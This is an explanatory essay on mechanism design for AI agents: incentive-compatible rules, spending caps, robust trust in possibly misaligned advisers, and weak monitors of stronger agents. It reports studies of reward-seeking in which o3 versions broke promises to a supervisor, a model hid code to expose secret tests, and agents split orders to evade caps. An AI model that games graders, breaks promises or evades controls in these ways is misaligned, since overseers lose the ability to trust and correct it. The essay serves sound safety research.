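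A mechanism with this property is ex post incentive compatible. If f(t) is the outcome, including payments, when the agents report the types t, the condition is that

uᵢ(f(t), t) ≥ uᵢ(f(tᵢ′, t₋ᵢ), t)

for every agent i, every combination of types t and every lie tᵢ′, where t₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' types. In words, no agent would regret its honesty after learning everyone else's type. The condition does assume that the others are honest. If B reported 5.8 instead of 4, A would win and pay 8.7 for something worth 8. Vickrey's rule gives the stronger guarantee that honesty is best whatever the others report.

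*Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) describes a practical advantage of *ex post* honesty for human traders. A player who can delay its report, or spy on the other player's information, may be tempted to lie once it knows more, and *ex post* honesty removes that temptation. AI agents that share files or can read one another's logs have many such opportunities.

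In 2005, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris asked when a rule can work for every possible set of beliefs, including beliefs about other agents' beliefs. Their answer, as Novikov states it, is that in a large class of settings, which they call separable, a rule works for all beliefs if and only if it is ex post incentive compatible. The class includes every case where the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of types. It also includes cases where the designer can adjust each agent's payments freely without balancing a budget, which is often possible with training rewards.

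One direction of the proof is simple, because if honesty is best for each set of types the others might have, it is also best on average, whatever probabilities the agent assigns to them. For the other direction, "every possible set of beliefs" includes certainty about the others' types, so honesty must be best for each set of types. Outside separable settings, the equivalence can fail, because a designer who would accept several outcomes can let the agents' beliefs determine which one occurs.

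### What robustness rules out

Let γ be 2 in the dataset example, so that each agent's value depends more on the other agent's test result than on its own. With results of 6 for A and 4 for B, the computer is worth 14 to A and 16 to B, so it should now go to B, the agent with the lower result.

No payment rule can achieve this for all beliefs. With B's result still at 4, if A's result is 3, A should win, and the computer is worth 11 to it, so the price can be at most 11. If A's result is 6, A should lose, but the computer is worth 14 to it, so it will claim a result of 3 unless the price is at least 14. No price meets both conditions. Ex post incentive compatibility requires γ to be below 1 here. Peer scores could still get the computer to the right agent if A's beliefs about B varied with A's own result and the company knew exactly how. The company therefore gives up some outcomes in exchange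 for not needing to know the agents' beliefs.

*Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* cites Athey and Miller's result that a buyer and seller can't always trade efficiently if honesty and participation must hold ex post and payments must balance in every case. Novikov reports that, under a regularity condition, a seller who plans for the worst beliefs its buyers might hold can't earn more than it would from the best mechanism in which honesty is each buyer's best choice whatever the others do.

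Even then, honesty may not be the only equilibrium. In the dataset example, A's best response is to lower its report by γ times B's exaggeration, or by γ times the sum of the others' exaggerations if there are more agents. Suppose there are three agents and no lie can be larger than 1. If γ is 0.4, the largest useful correction is 0.8, so no agent will lie by more than that. Repeating the argument lowers the limit to 0.64, and eventually towards zero. If γ is 0.6, the first limit is 1.2, so the argument rules out nothing. A 2009 theorem by Bergemann and Morris shows that, under some further assumptions, every equilibrium is honest exactly when a shrinking condition of this kind holds. Novikov calls this condition substantially stronger than ex post incentive compatibility.

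A company may also be unsure how likely the facts are. Gao and Luo (2025), in *Prior-Free Predictions for Persuasion*, study a sender that chooses what evidence to gather and a receiver that commits to how it will respond. In the earlier machine example, the agent always wants the company to buy. If the company commits to buying only when the evidence proves that it needs the machine, the agent gathers conclusive evidence, whether the chance that it does is 30% or 3%. Gao and Luo prove that the receiver can carry out every rule linking decisions to facts in this way, whatever the initial probabilities, if and only if one decision is the sender's least favourite in all circumstances.

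### When the company knows only a limit on the bias

Unlike ex post incentive compatibility, the worst-case approach of He and colleagues helps a company that can offer only permissions and has no idea how likely different biases are. With this approach, the company in the purchasing problem judges a rule by its expected loss at the worst value of θ.

With a fixed set of permitted amounts, the company can't get its worst-case loss below b², or below 1/4 if b is above 1/2. Any fixed set that lets the agent's spending respond to θ must, at some value of θ, leave spending at least b away from what the company wants. Letting the agent choose any amount from 0 to 1 already achieves b². So does the cap of 1 − b from the section on permissions, since it never leaves spending more than b away from what the company wants. If b is below 1/2, a cautious company can therefore use that cap without worsening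 its worst case, and it does better on average than with free choice if all values of θ are in fact equally likely.

Randomising improves the worst case. If b is 0.5, the company could fix spending at 0.25 with probability 1/3, and otherwise let the agent choose between 0.5 and 1. The fixed amount does badly when θ is high, and the range does badly when θ is low. The worst expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.1875. The best random rule, with its default amount a₀ and a randomised range above a gap, has a worst loss of a₀², where

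a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)).

With randomising, this is 0.166 for a bias of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for fixed rules, and 0.081 for a bias of 0.3, compared with 0.09. For a bias of 0.1, the gain is less than one part in a thousand, so randomising matters only for badly aligned agents.

The same rule remains optimal when the company knows only that the bias is between 0 and b, even if the bias changes with θ in an unknown way. The company therefore needs to know only the direction of the bias and an upper limit on its size. However, a cautiously high limit produces a rule designed for an agent much more biased than the one the company probably has.

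### Choosing what a possibly hostile AI can see

An upper limit is of little use if the AI might want to do as much harm as possible. *Friend or Foe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang, considers a designer who can constrain such an AI only by choosing what information it receives.

In the paper's example, a hospital decides which patients to treat. Its payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for not treating. The hospital knows from past data what share of patients need treatment. It gives the AI another attribute of each patient and asks how that attribute relates to the need for treatment. It then treats each group of patients with the same attribute value if the AI reports that at least half of them need treatment. An aligned AI reports the truth. A misaligned AI tries to minimise the hospital's payoff, but its report must agree with the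 known share, or the hospital would catch it. The hospital weighs the best case, where the AI is aligned and the attribute is useful, against the worst case, where the AI is misaligned and the attribute gives it the most scope for harm.

If 30% of patients need treatment, the hospital might use an attribute that picks out 10% of all patients. It gains at most 0.1, if all of these patients need treatment, and loses at most 0.1, if none do. The AI can't get the other 90% treated, because it would have to claim that at least 45% of all patients need treatment, more than the 30% who do. Making the group larger, up to 30%, raises the possible gain and the possible loss equally. The hospital should therefore use a group of 30% if it thinks the AI is more likely to be aligned than not, and otherwise show the AI nothing.

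The AI has more room to lie when 40% of patients need treatment. If the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the smaller group contains exactly those who need treatment, the AI can claim that nobody in the smaller group needs it and two-thirds of the larger group do. The claim matches the known 40% overall rate, so the hospital treats the 60% who don't need treatment and leaves the other 40% untreated. The hospital loses 0.6, whereas the most it could gain from the attribute is 0.4.

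An attribute that picks out slightly under 20% of patients prevents this lie, because the AI would have to claim that half of the remaining patients (just over 80%) need treatment, which is over 40% of all patients. The hospital can then gain or lose about 0.2. It should use the 40% group if the chance of misalignment is below one-third, the 20% group if it is between one-third and one-half, and no attribute if it is higher.

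A hospital with data on many kinds of patients can set a policy for each kind. Fudenberg and Liang show that as the hospital becomes more worried about misalignment, it should first restrict the AI for kinds where the share needing treatment is just above one-third or just below two-thirds, and last for kinds where the share is close to half. In an extension, the hospital can also limit how informative an attribute could be. If at most a third of patients need treatment, a moderately worried hospital should pick attributes that can prove a patient needs treatment but can't prove that a patient doesn't.

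All these limits depend on accurate data. If the hospital's figure for the share of patients needing treatment is wrong, a misaligned AI may be able to lie more than the hospital thinks, and the hospital might also conclude that an honest AI is lying.

### How far to believe advice

A company may have little control over what an AI adviser knows but full control over how it responds. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, suppose that the adviser reports its belief truthfully with a known probability α and could otherwise send any message. The company wants the rule with the highest value of

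α × (expected payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected payoff that any other messages could cause).

They stress that the company considers the worst case because it can't rule out any particular message from a misaligned adviser, not because it expects the adviser to be hostile.

Under the best rule, the company defines a trust region, a set of reported beliefs that it takes at face value, and replaces any reported belief outside the region with one on its boundary. This limits how much any report can sway the company, and therefore how much damage a misaligned adviser can do with an extreme report.

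For example, suppose a supplier has a 50% chance of failing, and the company must decide what share of an order to move to a backup. The right share is 1 if the supplier fails and 0 if it doesn't, and the loss is the squared error. The adviser's estimate of the chance of failure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. With no advice, the company moves half the order and loses 0.25. If it were certain the adviser was aligned, it would lose 0.167 on average. The figures below apply their result to this case, and both losses listed there assume the worst behaviour from a misaligned adviser.

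| Chance that the adviser is aligned | Estimates to take at face value | Loss with the best rule | Loss if the company believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | None | 0.250 | 0.458 or more |
| 60% | 45% to 55% | 0.247 | 0.400 |
| 90% | 24% to 76% | 0.203 | 0.225 |
| 99% | 8% to 92% | 0.172 | 0.173 |

If the adviser has a 90% chance of being aligned, the company should treat a report that the supplier is certain to fail as meaning a 76% chance of failure. A misaligned adviser in this example always sends a report from the wrong end of the scale, so moderate estimates come only from an aligned adviser and are safe to believe. By contrast, the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model has a known bias and gives vague reports across the whole scale.

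The company doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance. The rule is already its best response to the most damaging adviser, so it has no reason to depart from it after hearing the report. The rule can therefore suit a company that can't make its promises believed, as long as the company's decision doesn't require a promise. Dworczak and Smolin also find that the company should keep its own information from the adviser and combine it with the reported belief in the ordinary way.

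When there are only two possible actions and the company has no information of its own, it either believes everything the adviser says or ignores it, with no partial trust. In the machine example, believing an adviser that knows the truth leads to the wrong choice with probability at most 1 − α, where α is the chance that the adviser is aligned. Ignoring the adviser leads to the wrong choice 30% of the time, so the company should listen only if α is above 70%.

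When there are many possible answers, advice can be useful even if the adviser is probably misaligned. If one of ten suppliers is the right one and all are equally likely, a guess is right 10% of the time. Following an adviser that is aligned with probability 0.2 is right at least 20% of the time. Dworczak and Smolin prove that a probability of alignment above one-half is always enough for useful information to be worth having, and that in some cases the threshold is as low as one divided by the number of possible states.

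*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that delegating every problem to an AI requires near-perfect alignment, but that delegating a particular kind of problem can make sense even if the AI is moderately misaligned, provided it is accurate enough or can do enough things that people can't.

The hospital and the company both need an estimate of the probability that their AI system is aligned, and neither model includes a way to get one. Repeated tests could provide it if the system can't tell that it is being tested. Dividing systems into truthful ones and saboteurs is also crude, because a purchasing agent with a bias of 0.1 is neither, and its reports are much more useful than a worst-case analysis implies.

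### A weak monitor for a stronger agent

A company that can't judge an agent's bias may have a second AI system that can. Bergemann and colleagues model a weak monitor that sees the purchasing agent's bias b, perhaps by reading the agent's written reasoning, but doesn't know the right spending level θ and can't do the purchasing itself. The monitor has its own bias, w, so it wants the company to spend θ + w.

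They compare three kinds of authority that the company could give the monitor. The monitor could approve or reject the agent, and if it rejects the agent, the company spends 1/2. It could choose which spending amounts to permit. Or it could set the reward for each level of spending. The table applies their formulas to a monitor with a bias of 0.1.

| What the monitor decides | Company's loss if the agent is unbiased | Company's loss if the agent's bias is 0.3 |
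|---|---|---|
| Whether to approve the agent | 0 | 0.090 |
| Which amounts to permit | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| The reward for each amount | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets rewards can deduct 2(b − w) from the agent's reward per unit spent, which makes the agent spend exactly θ + w, so the company loses w² regardless of the agent's bias. A monitor that sets permissions caps the biased agent at 0.9, although the company would prefer 0.7. It also imposes a pointless minimum of 0.2 on the unbiased agent. A monitor with only a veto approves both agents. The company would rather it rejected the biased one, because the company would lose only 0.083 from spending 1/2.

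More authority lets the monitor make better use of what it sees, but also lets it pursue its own bias, so a more biased monitor should have less authority. In this example, the veto is best if the chance that the agent is biased is below about 9%, letting the monitor set permissions is best if the chance is between about 9% and 12%, and control over rewards is best above about 12%.

### Making the monitor honest

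The company can do better still by limiting which rewards the monitor may choose. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu of rewards under which the company loses nothing, and the company needs to know only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias.

The monitor reports the agent's bias as b̂, and the company charges the agent 2b̂ per unit for spending between 0 and 1. If the report is honest, the charge cancels the agent's bias and the agent spends θ. If the monitor understates the true bias b, the agent behaves as if its bias were b − b̂. A monitor that wants spending to be w higher than θ would therefore report b − w and get the spending it wants.

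To prevent this, the menu also permits two extreme amounts, ā and 1 − ā, and forbids everything else. With ā at 1.8, these are 1.8 and −0.8. The company sets the reward for spending 1.8 at 0.64 − 3.6b̂. The agent then prefers 1.8 to 1 only when

θ + (b − b̂) > 1.

This never happens after an honest report. If the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, it happens whenever θ is above 0.9. If the monitor overstates the bias, the reward for −0.8 similarly tempts the agent to spend far too little when θ is low.

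Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and it understates the agent's bias by 0.1. When θ is below 0.9, the agent spends θ + 0.1, which is exactly what the monitor wants. This reduces the monitor's expected loss by 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009. When θ is above 0.9, the agent spends 1.8, which adds about 0.055 to that expected loss, so the lie leaves the monitor worse off overall.

The proof shows that the same is true of every lie and every monitor with a bias of at most w̄ in either direction, provided that

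ā > 1 + w̄ + √(w̄² + 2w̄).

An extreme amount of 1.8 is enough to deter lying by any monitor with a bias up to about 0.18. The monitor's gain from a lie is roughly proportional to its bias, but the harm from an extreme purchase grows with the square of the distance, so a large enough extreme deters every monitor whose bias is within the limit. In principle, the monitor could even be a copy of the agent, with the same bias of 0.3, if ā were at least 2.14.

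### When an honest monitor makes a mistake

The result assumes the monitor reads the agent's bias perfectly. Bergemann and colleagues don't calculate the loss from an honest mistake, but their formulas imply it, because the agent responds to an error just as it would to a lie.

If the monitor accidentally understates the bias by 0.1, the agent spends 0.1 too much when θ is below 0.9, which adds 0.009 to the company's loss. When θ is higher, the agent spends 1.8, which adds another 0.072. The company's loss therefore rises from 0 to about 0.081, almost the 0.083 it would lose without using AI. Overstating the bias by 0.1 produces the same loss. Without the extreme amounts, the same mistake by an otherwise honest monitor would produce a loss of only 0.01.

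The company could instead let the monitor set any reward it likes, and lose 0.01 because of the monitor's own bias. By the same arithmetic, the menu is better than this free choice only if the monitor's errors are smaller than about 0.015. If the errors are 0.1 in either direction, the company loses about 0.081 with the menu and 0.02 on average without it. It would be hard for a weak system to estimate the agent's bias to within 0.015, especially if the agent's written reasoning leaves out some of what influences the agent.

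Lowering ā reduces the loss from errors, but it also reduces the largest monitor bias that the menu can handle. If the company is sure that the monitor's bias is at most 0.1, it can set ā to 1.56, and an error of 0.1 then causes a loss of about 0.046. If it has to allow for a bias of 0.3 and sets ā to 2.14, the same error causes a loss of about 0.151, nearly twice the loss from having no AI. A company that knows less about the monitor's alignment therefore needs a more accurate monitor.

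The company must also be willing to carry out the extreme amounts. It has to let the agent spend £1.8 million when the company needs at most £1 million, and define what spending minus £0.8 million means, such as selling off stock. If the monitor expects the company to block such a purchase at the last moment, it no longer has a reason to report honestly.

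## Checking whether a mechanism works on a trained model

Every mechanism so far relies on an agent that has fixed preferences, understands the rules and does whatever serves those preferences best. Training doesn't reliably produce such an agent, because a model may end up pursuing something that only accompanied high scores. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but ran to the end and ignored the coin.

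### Habits and incentives

Suppose the purchasing agent has a bias of 0.1, and the company trains it with a charge of 0.2 per unit of spending. The agent learns to spend exactly θ. It may do this because it weighs the charge against its preference for spending more, or because training gave it a habit of spending θ. The agent's spending would differ between these two cases only if the charge changed.

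| Charge per unit | Spending if the agent weighs the charge | Spending if the agent has a habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, as in training | θ | θ |
| 0 | θ + 0.1 | θ |
| 0.4 | θ − 0.1 | θ |

The company can steer the agent by announcing a new charge if the agent weighs the charge when it acts, but an agent that acts from habit won't respond until the company retrains it. Incentive compatibility is still useful for an agent that acts from habit, because a rule that rewards lying will reinforce any lie the agent tries during training. But training can't discourage a deviation that the agent never tries, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence of how the agent will handle temptations that arise only later. Peer scores and debate changed models' behaviour through training, so those experiments don't show how the models would respond to new rules.

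In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes will earn reward. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents implied that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while the company's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. They used fine-tuning instead of a prompt because a capable model may disbelieve a claim in a prompt or take it for a test. The documents always contrasted what the grader rewards with what someone else wants, because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might conclude that users want the same thing.

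A check of the method used three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method identified the right target in most tests, though the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three out of four tests.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete the work only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they implied that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's behavior depended much more on the implied reward, which makes it much closer to the agent that mechanism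 design assumes.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the released model may behave differently. The early version also broke fewer promises after either set of documents than before, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. The effect of training also varies widely between models. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift in its coding style towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points, but similar training of Kimi K2.5 raised it only from 2 to 15.

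A model that responds to reward this way is easier for a designer to influence but also more dangerous. Højmark and colleagues point out that it has no reason to behave as intended when no grader is present, and will pursue whatever a flawed grader approves of. Some models may seek approval only to protect another goal. They would stop seeking it once graders could no longer affect that goal, like an agent in its last month of service.

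### When a prompt describes a mechanism

Researchers can describe a mechanism in a prompt and see what the model does, instead of training the model under it. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale, using GPT-5.1 to turn risks from an MIT repository into 1,535 stories in which two parties each choose between two actions.

In one story, the defence ministers of rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both refuse than if both agree. Other stories are games of Chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and the worst outcome is that neither does. Most of the rest test whether the parties can coordinate. Without any mechanism, 15 models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 61% of stories.

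Cobben and colleagues then gave six models the same stories with a short addition, which took one of five forms:

- a message from the other party about what it will do;
- a contract that binds the other party to an action;
- a private recommendation from a trusted mediator;
- a penalty for failing to take a particular action;
- a payment from the other party for taking a particular action.

Each addition had a conversational wording, a formal one, one that stressed credibility and one that stressed morality. Depending on the model, the rate of socially best play rose by between 0.04 and 0.31, from an average of 0.62. The rate of equilibrium play started at 0.44 and changed by between −0.01 and 0.04.

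The mediator produced the largest average gain of the five, 0.31, although its advice doesn't change anyone's payoff. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, advice gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate. But about 93% of outcomes with a mediator were socially best, and almost a third of the stories are Prisoner's Dilemmas, so the models must have cooperated in at least about three-quarters of those dilemmas.

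All five additions name an action from the best joint outcome, so the models may have chosen that action because it was named. The penalties and payments are also described only as "substantial" or "significant", so a model can't work out whether they outweigh what it would gain by refusing.

The models may have responded to incentives even though equilibrium play changed little. Cobben and colleagues appear to have scored equilibrium play using the original payoffs. A large enough penalty makes cooperation the new equilibrium, so a model that responded perfectly to the penalty would be scored as moving away from equilibrium.

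In Chicken, the models did seem to respond to incentives, but contracts raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. Going straight is the better choice for a player who believes the other will swerve. Both players received that assurance and nothing enforced it, so both often went straight. An enforced contract would have prevented this by holding at least one of them to its promise.

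The wording of the game also mattered. In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, the 15 models ended in mutual defection 32% of the time. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed 14 of the models only the payoffs, the rate was about 91%. The models may have cared about harm that was described in the stories but missing from the payoffs, or they may have responded to the style of the question. Either way, a designer couldn't have predicted their choices in the stories from the payoffs alone. Although the experiment is good evidence that describing a mechanism changes what models do, it is poor evidence that incentives cause the change.

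### Changing the numbers without changing the game

A sharper test is to change something that shouldn't affect the model's behaviour. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models each play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against a copy of themselves. They multiplied all the penalties by a common factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. This is like changing the currency, so an agent that cares only about the penalties should behave the same way.

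The rate of cooperation changed with scale in all five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed least, with a gap of 0.081 between its highest and lowest rates. Grok 4.20 had a gap of 0.636, cooperating 27% of the time at one scale and 91% at another. The models often moved in opposite directions, so the average over all five varied by only 0.154 and hid most of the effect. At the two smallest scales, every model cooperated more when its prompt described it as selfish than when the prompt described it as cooperative.

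Han and colleagues note that the prediction of no change holds only if the agent's choices depend on the penalties alone. A model that also gives a fixed weight to avoiding betrayal could reasonably behave differently as the stakes rise. But larger penalties should outweigh that fixed weight and lead to more betrayal, whereas Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more. Three of the five models are small, cheap versions, so the results may not carry over to the most capable systems.

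This affects any experiment that tests a mechanism by raising a reward. If a model's behaviour changes when the numbers change but the incentives don't, a change after a larger reward isn't enough to show that the model responded to the incentive.

### How stable a model's preferences are

Other studies test whether models have consistent preferences at all. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examines how 30 models choose between short-term and long-term rewards. Relabeling the options made little difference to most models in most conditions. But changing the story around the choice shifted some models' preference for the long-term option by more than 20 percentage points, while it had little effect on others.

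*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests six models that judge flights, apartments and hotels on a person's behalf. The models' judgments of single items and their choices between pairs of priced offers persistently failed to fit any one set of values. Because the models were judging someone else's preferences, the results don't show that their own preferences are inconsistent. The results matter for a company that asks an AI agent to bid for it, because Vickrey's auction rewards an honest bid, and an agent has no single honest bid if its valuation depends on how the company asks for it.

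There is also evidence that models' choices can be coherent. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study in which larger models' choices between pairs of outcomes fit a single scale of value better than smaller models' choices did. In another study they cite, about forty models faced moral dilemmas, and at least one model from each major provider behaved as if it had a fairly stable moral scale. Treating a model as if it had preferences may therefore suit some models in some settings, and a designer has to check whether it suits the model and the kind of prompt the company will use.

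### How many steps ahead a mechanism needs

An agent with stable preferences can still fail to work out which actions serve those preferences. Economists often describe this with levels of reasoning. A level-0 player acts without strategy, and a player at each higher level responds as well as it can to a player one level below. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), people usually stop at level 1 or 2, while how deep a reasoning model can go depends on its computing budget, the length of text it can handle and its training data.

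Models can be limited by how well they adapt as well as by how deeply they reason. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared models with people in Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even reasoning models sometimes struggled to find good strategies when they had to adapt to an opponent. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes that larger models reason more deeply but each keeps to one level of reasoning throughout a repeated game. If that is right, a company can't count on an agent to learn a complicated rule by playing under it.

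Mechanisms differ greatly in how much reasoning they require from participants. Under a spending cap, the agent only has to pick the permitted amount it likes best. In Vickrey's auction, a bidder doesn't have to predict what the other bidders will do. The challenge procedure works only if the agent and the monitor can each predict what the other will do. A simpler mechanism may therefore work better in practice than one with a stronger theoretical guarantee.

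### A procedure for checking

A company can check a mechanism in five steps:

1. Write down every assumption behind the mechanism, and what the agent should do if all of them hold. Include the changes that should have no effect.
2. Change the reward and keep the wording fixed, then change the wording and keep the reward fixed. An agent that responds to incentives should react to the first change and ignore the second. For a mechanism like those in GT-HarmBench, the company could keep the text and swap the action it names, so that the penalty falls on cooperation.
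3. Offer the agent a profitable way to break the rules, including double deviations, in which it first lies and then disobeys. If honesty and obedience are in its interest, they should survive the offer. If several agents are involved, test each against opponents with fixed strategies as well as against other models, as *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) does. The comparison shows whether interaction between models makes them more sensitive to the wording of a game.
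4. Repeat the tests with abler models, since a weak model may obey only because it hasn't found the deviation. Højmark and colleagues cite a METR evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.
5. Break each assumption on purpose and measure the company's loss.

Passing these tests doesn't prove that a mechanism works, because the agent may recognise them as tests. Failing them is more informative, since a mechanism that fails in a simulation is unlikely to work better in real use.

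### Testing the cap on spending

For the purchasing agent with a bias of 0.1, a cap of 0.9 is best for the company if the agent learns θ, always wants to spend θ + 0.1, and can't get around the limit. This also assumes that the cap doesn't change what the agent wants. That may not hold for a language model, because the cap is also a number in its prompt and the model may treat it as a target.

The company can test this by changing only the cap. When θ is 0.4, the agent should spend 0.5 whether the cap is 0.9 or 0.7. If the agent instead moves each order one-fifth of the way towards the cap, it will spend 0.58 under the higher cap and 0.54 under the lower one. If its orders also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the company needs about 100 trials under each cap to detect the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing it.

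Next, the company can raise the bias to 0.2 by changing the objective it gives the agent. Spending should rise by 0.1 wherever the cap allows it, and the agent should reach the cap of 0.9 once θ exceeds 0.7, rather than 0.8. The company should then repeat the test on a copy fine-tuned to overspend, in case a trained bias is harder to override.

The company can give the agent a profitable deviation by letting it place two orders in a month in a simulated payment system. The temptation to do so grows with θ. An agent that wants to spend 0.95 loses only 0.0025 by stopping at 0.9, while one that wants to spend 1.1 loses 0.04. The company should therefore concentrate its tests on the months when it needs the most. More capable models are also more likely to think of splitting an order without a hint.

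The last step is to calculate what each failure would cost.

| What happens under a cap of 0.9 | Company's loss |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 0.009 |
| The agent splits orders to evade the cap | 0.010 |
| The agent moves each order one-fifth of the way towards the cap | 0.028 |
| The agent's bias is 0.3, not 0.1 | 0.063 |
| The agent's bias is 0.3 and it evades the cap | 0.090 |
| The agent always spends 0.9 | 0.243 |

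When the bias is 0.1, evasion does little harm because the cap was providing little benefit. Treating the cap as a target is much worse. A drift of one-fifth makes the loss more than three times as large, and an agent that always spends the maximum causes almost three times the loss the company would have without any AI. The company should therefore check for drift before it spends money on making the cap harder to evade.

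The company can also fix the problem with little effort by leaving the cap out of the prompt and having the payment system reduce larger orders to 0.9. The agent then has no number to aim for, but it may still learn the limit from experience, so the company would need to repeat the test after the agent has made some purchases.

### Assumptions that recur

Four assumptions appear in many of the mechanisms, and each calls for a test of its own.

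Some proofs let rewards be as large as necessary. For example, peer scores needed a scale of 5,000 when two types of agent had similar beliefs. In theory, a larger scale only makes honesty more attractive, but models can respond to the size of numbers in ways unrelated to incentives. A company should therefore test such a mechanism at the scale it intends to use and not rely on a small pilot alone.

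Scoring rules and contracts that pay a share of the savings depend on outcomes that the company can measure, so the useful deviation to offer a simulated agent is the ability to edit the savings figures. The company can then compare the recorded savings with what the agent actually saved.

Caps and coupled rewards rely on some knowledge of the agents' biases. A company can estimate an agent's bias from what the agent spends in tests, but the estimate applies only to the prompts used in those tests. The calculation of the cap should account for how much the estimates vary across prompts, as it would for any other uncertainty about the bias.

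Lastly, many guarantees cover only the equilibrium that the designer hopes for. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) proves that the revelation principle holds in every setting only if the designer assumes that agents will play the equilibrium the designer likes best. Theory often can't settle which equilibrium they will play, but the company can run many pairs of agents from different starting points and count how many reach each one. In the peer-score example, the decision is always right in the honest equilibrium and right half the time in the dishonest one. If one pair in five settled on the dishonest equilibrium, the company would make the right decision 90% of the time.

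### Incentives and values

Some critics object that mechanisms change how an AI system behaves without correcting its goals. A cap doesn't make the purchasing agent want the right amount, and an agent that only follows incentives will misbehave as soon as it finds a gap in the rules. These critics think developers should focus on giving AI systems good values.

The evidence on reward-seeking supports part of this objection. The late version of o3 kept its promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but stopped when that belief changed. The same evidence is also a problem for the alternative of instilling values by training, because training uses graders too. Højmark and colleagues warn that when developers train a reward-seeking model not to misbehave, it may learn only what graders reward in those situations and keep its underlying preferences. The developers would then wrongly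 think they had corrected its values.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that training alone can't guarantee that a model's goals match its developer's. They propose complementing training on human feedback with rules, monitoring and sanctions that apply while AI agents are at work. Their case is theoretical and depends on agents responding to sanctions, so a company would have to test whether its agents do.

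In the purchasing example, the best cap saves the company a lot when the bias is 0.3 and very little when it is 0.1, so the cap is less necessary when the model has better values. Training that reduced the bias from 0.3 to 0.1 would lower the loss by more than the cap does alone. But a company that can't be sure how well its training worked has good reason to keep the cap, since it helps most when training has failed.

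In the o3 experiments, sensitivity to the grader grew as training for ability continued, so adding more rewards in training may also teach a model to study whoever gives them. Permissions set in deployment, such as a spending cap, don't carry this risk because they don't change the model, unless the developer later trains on records of how it behaved under them.
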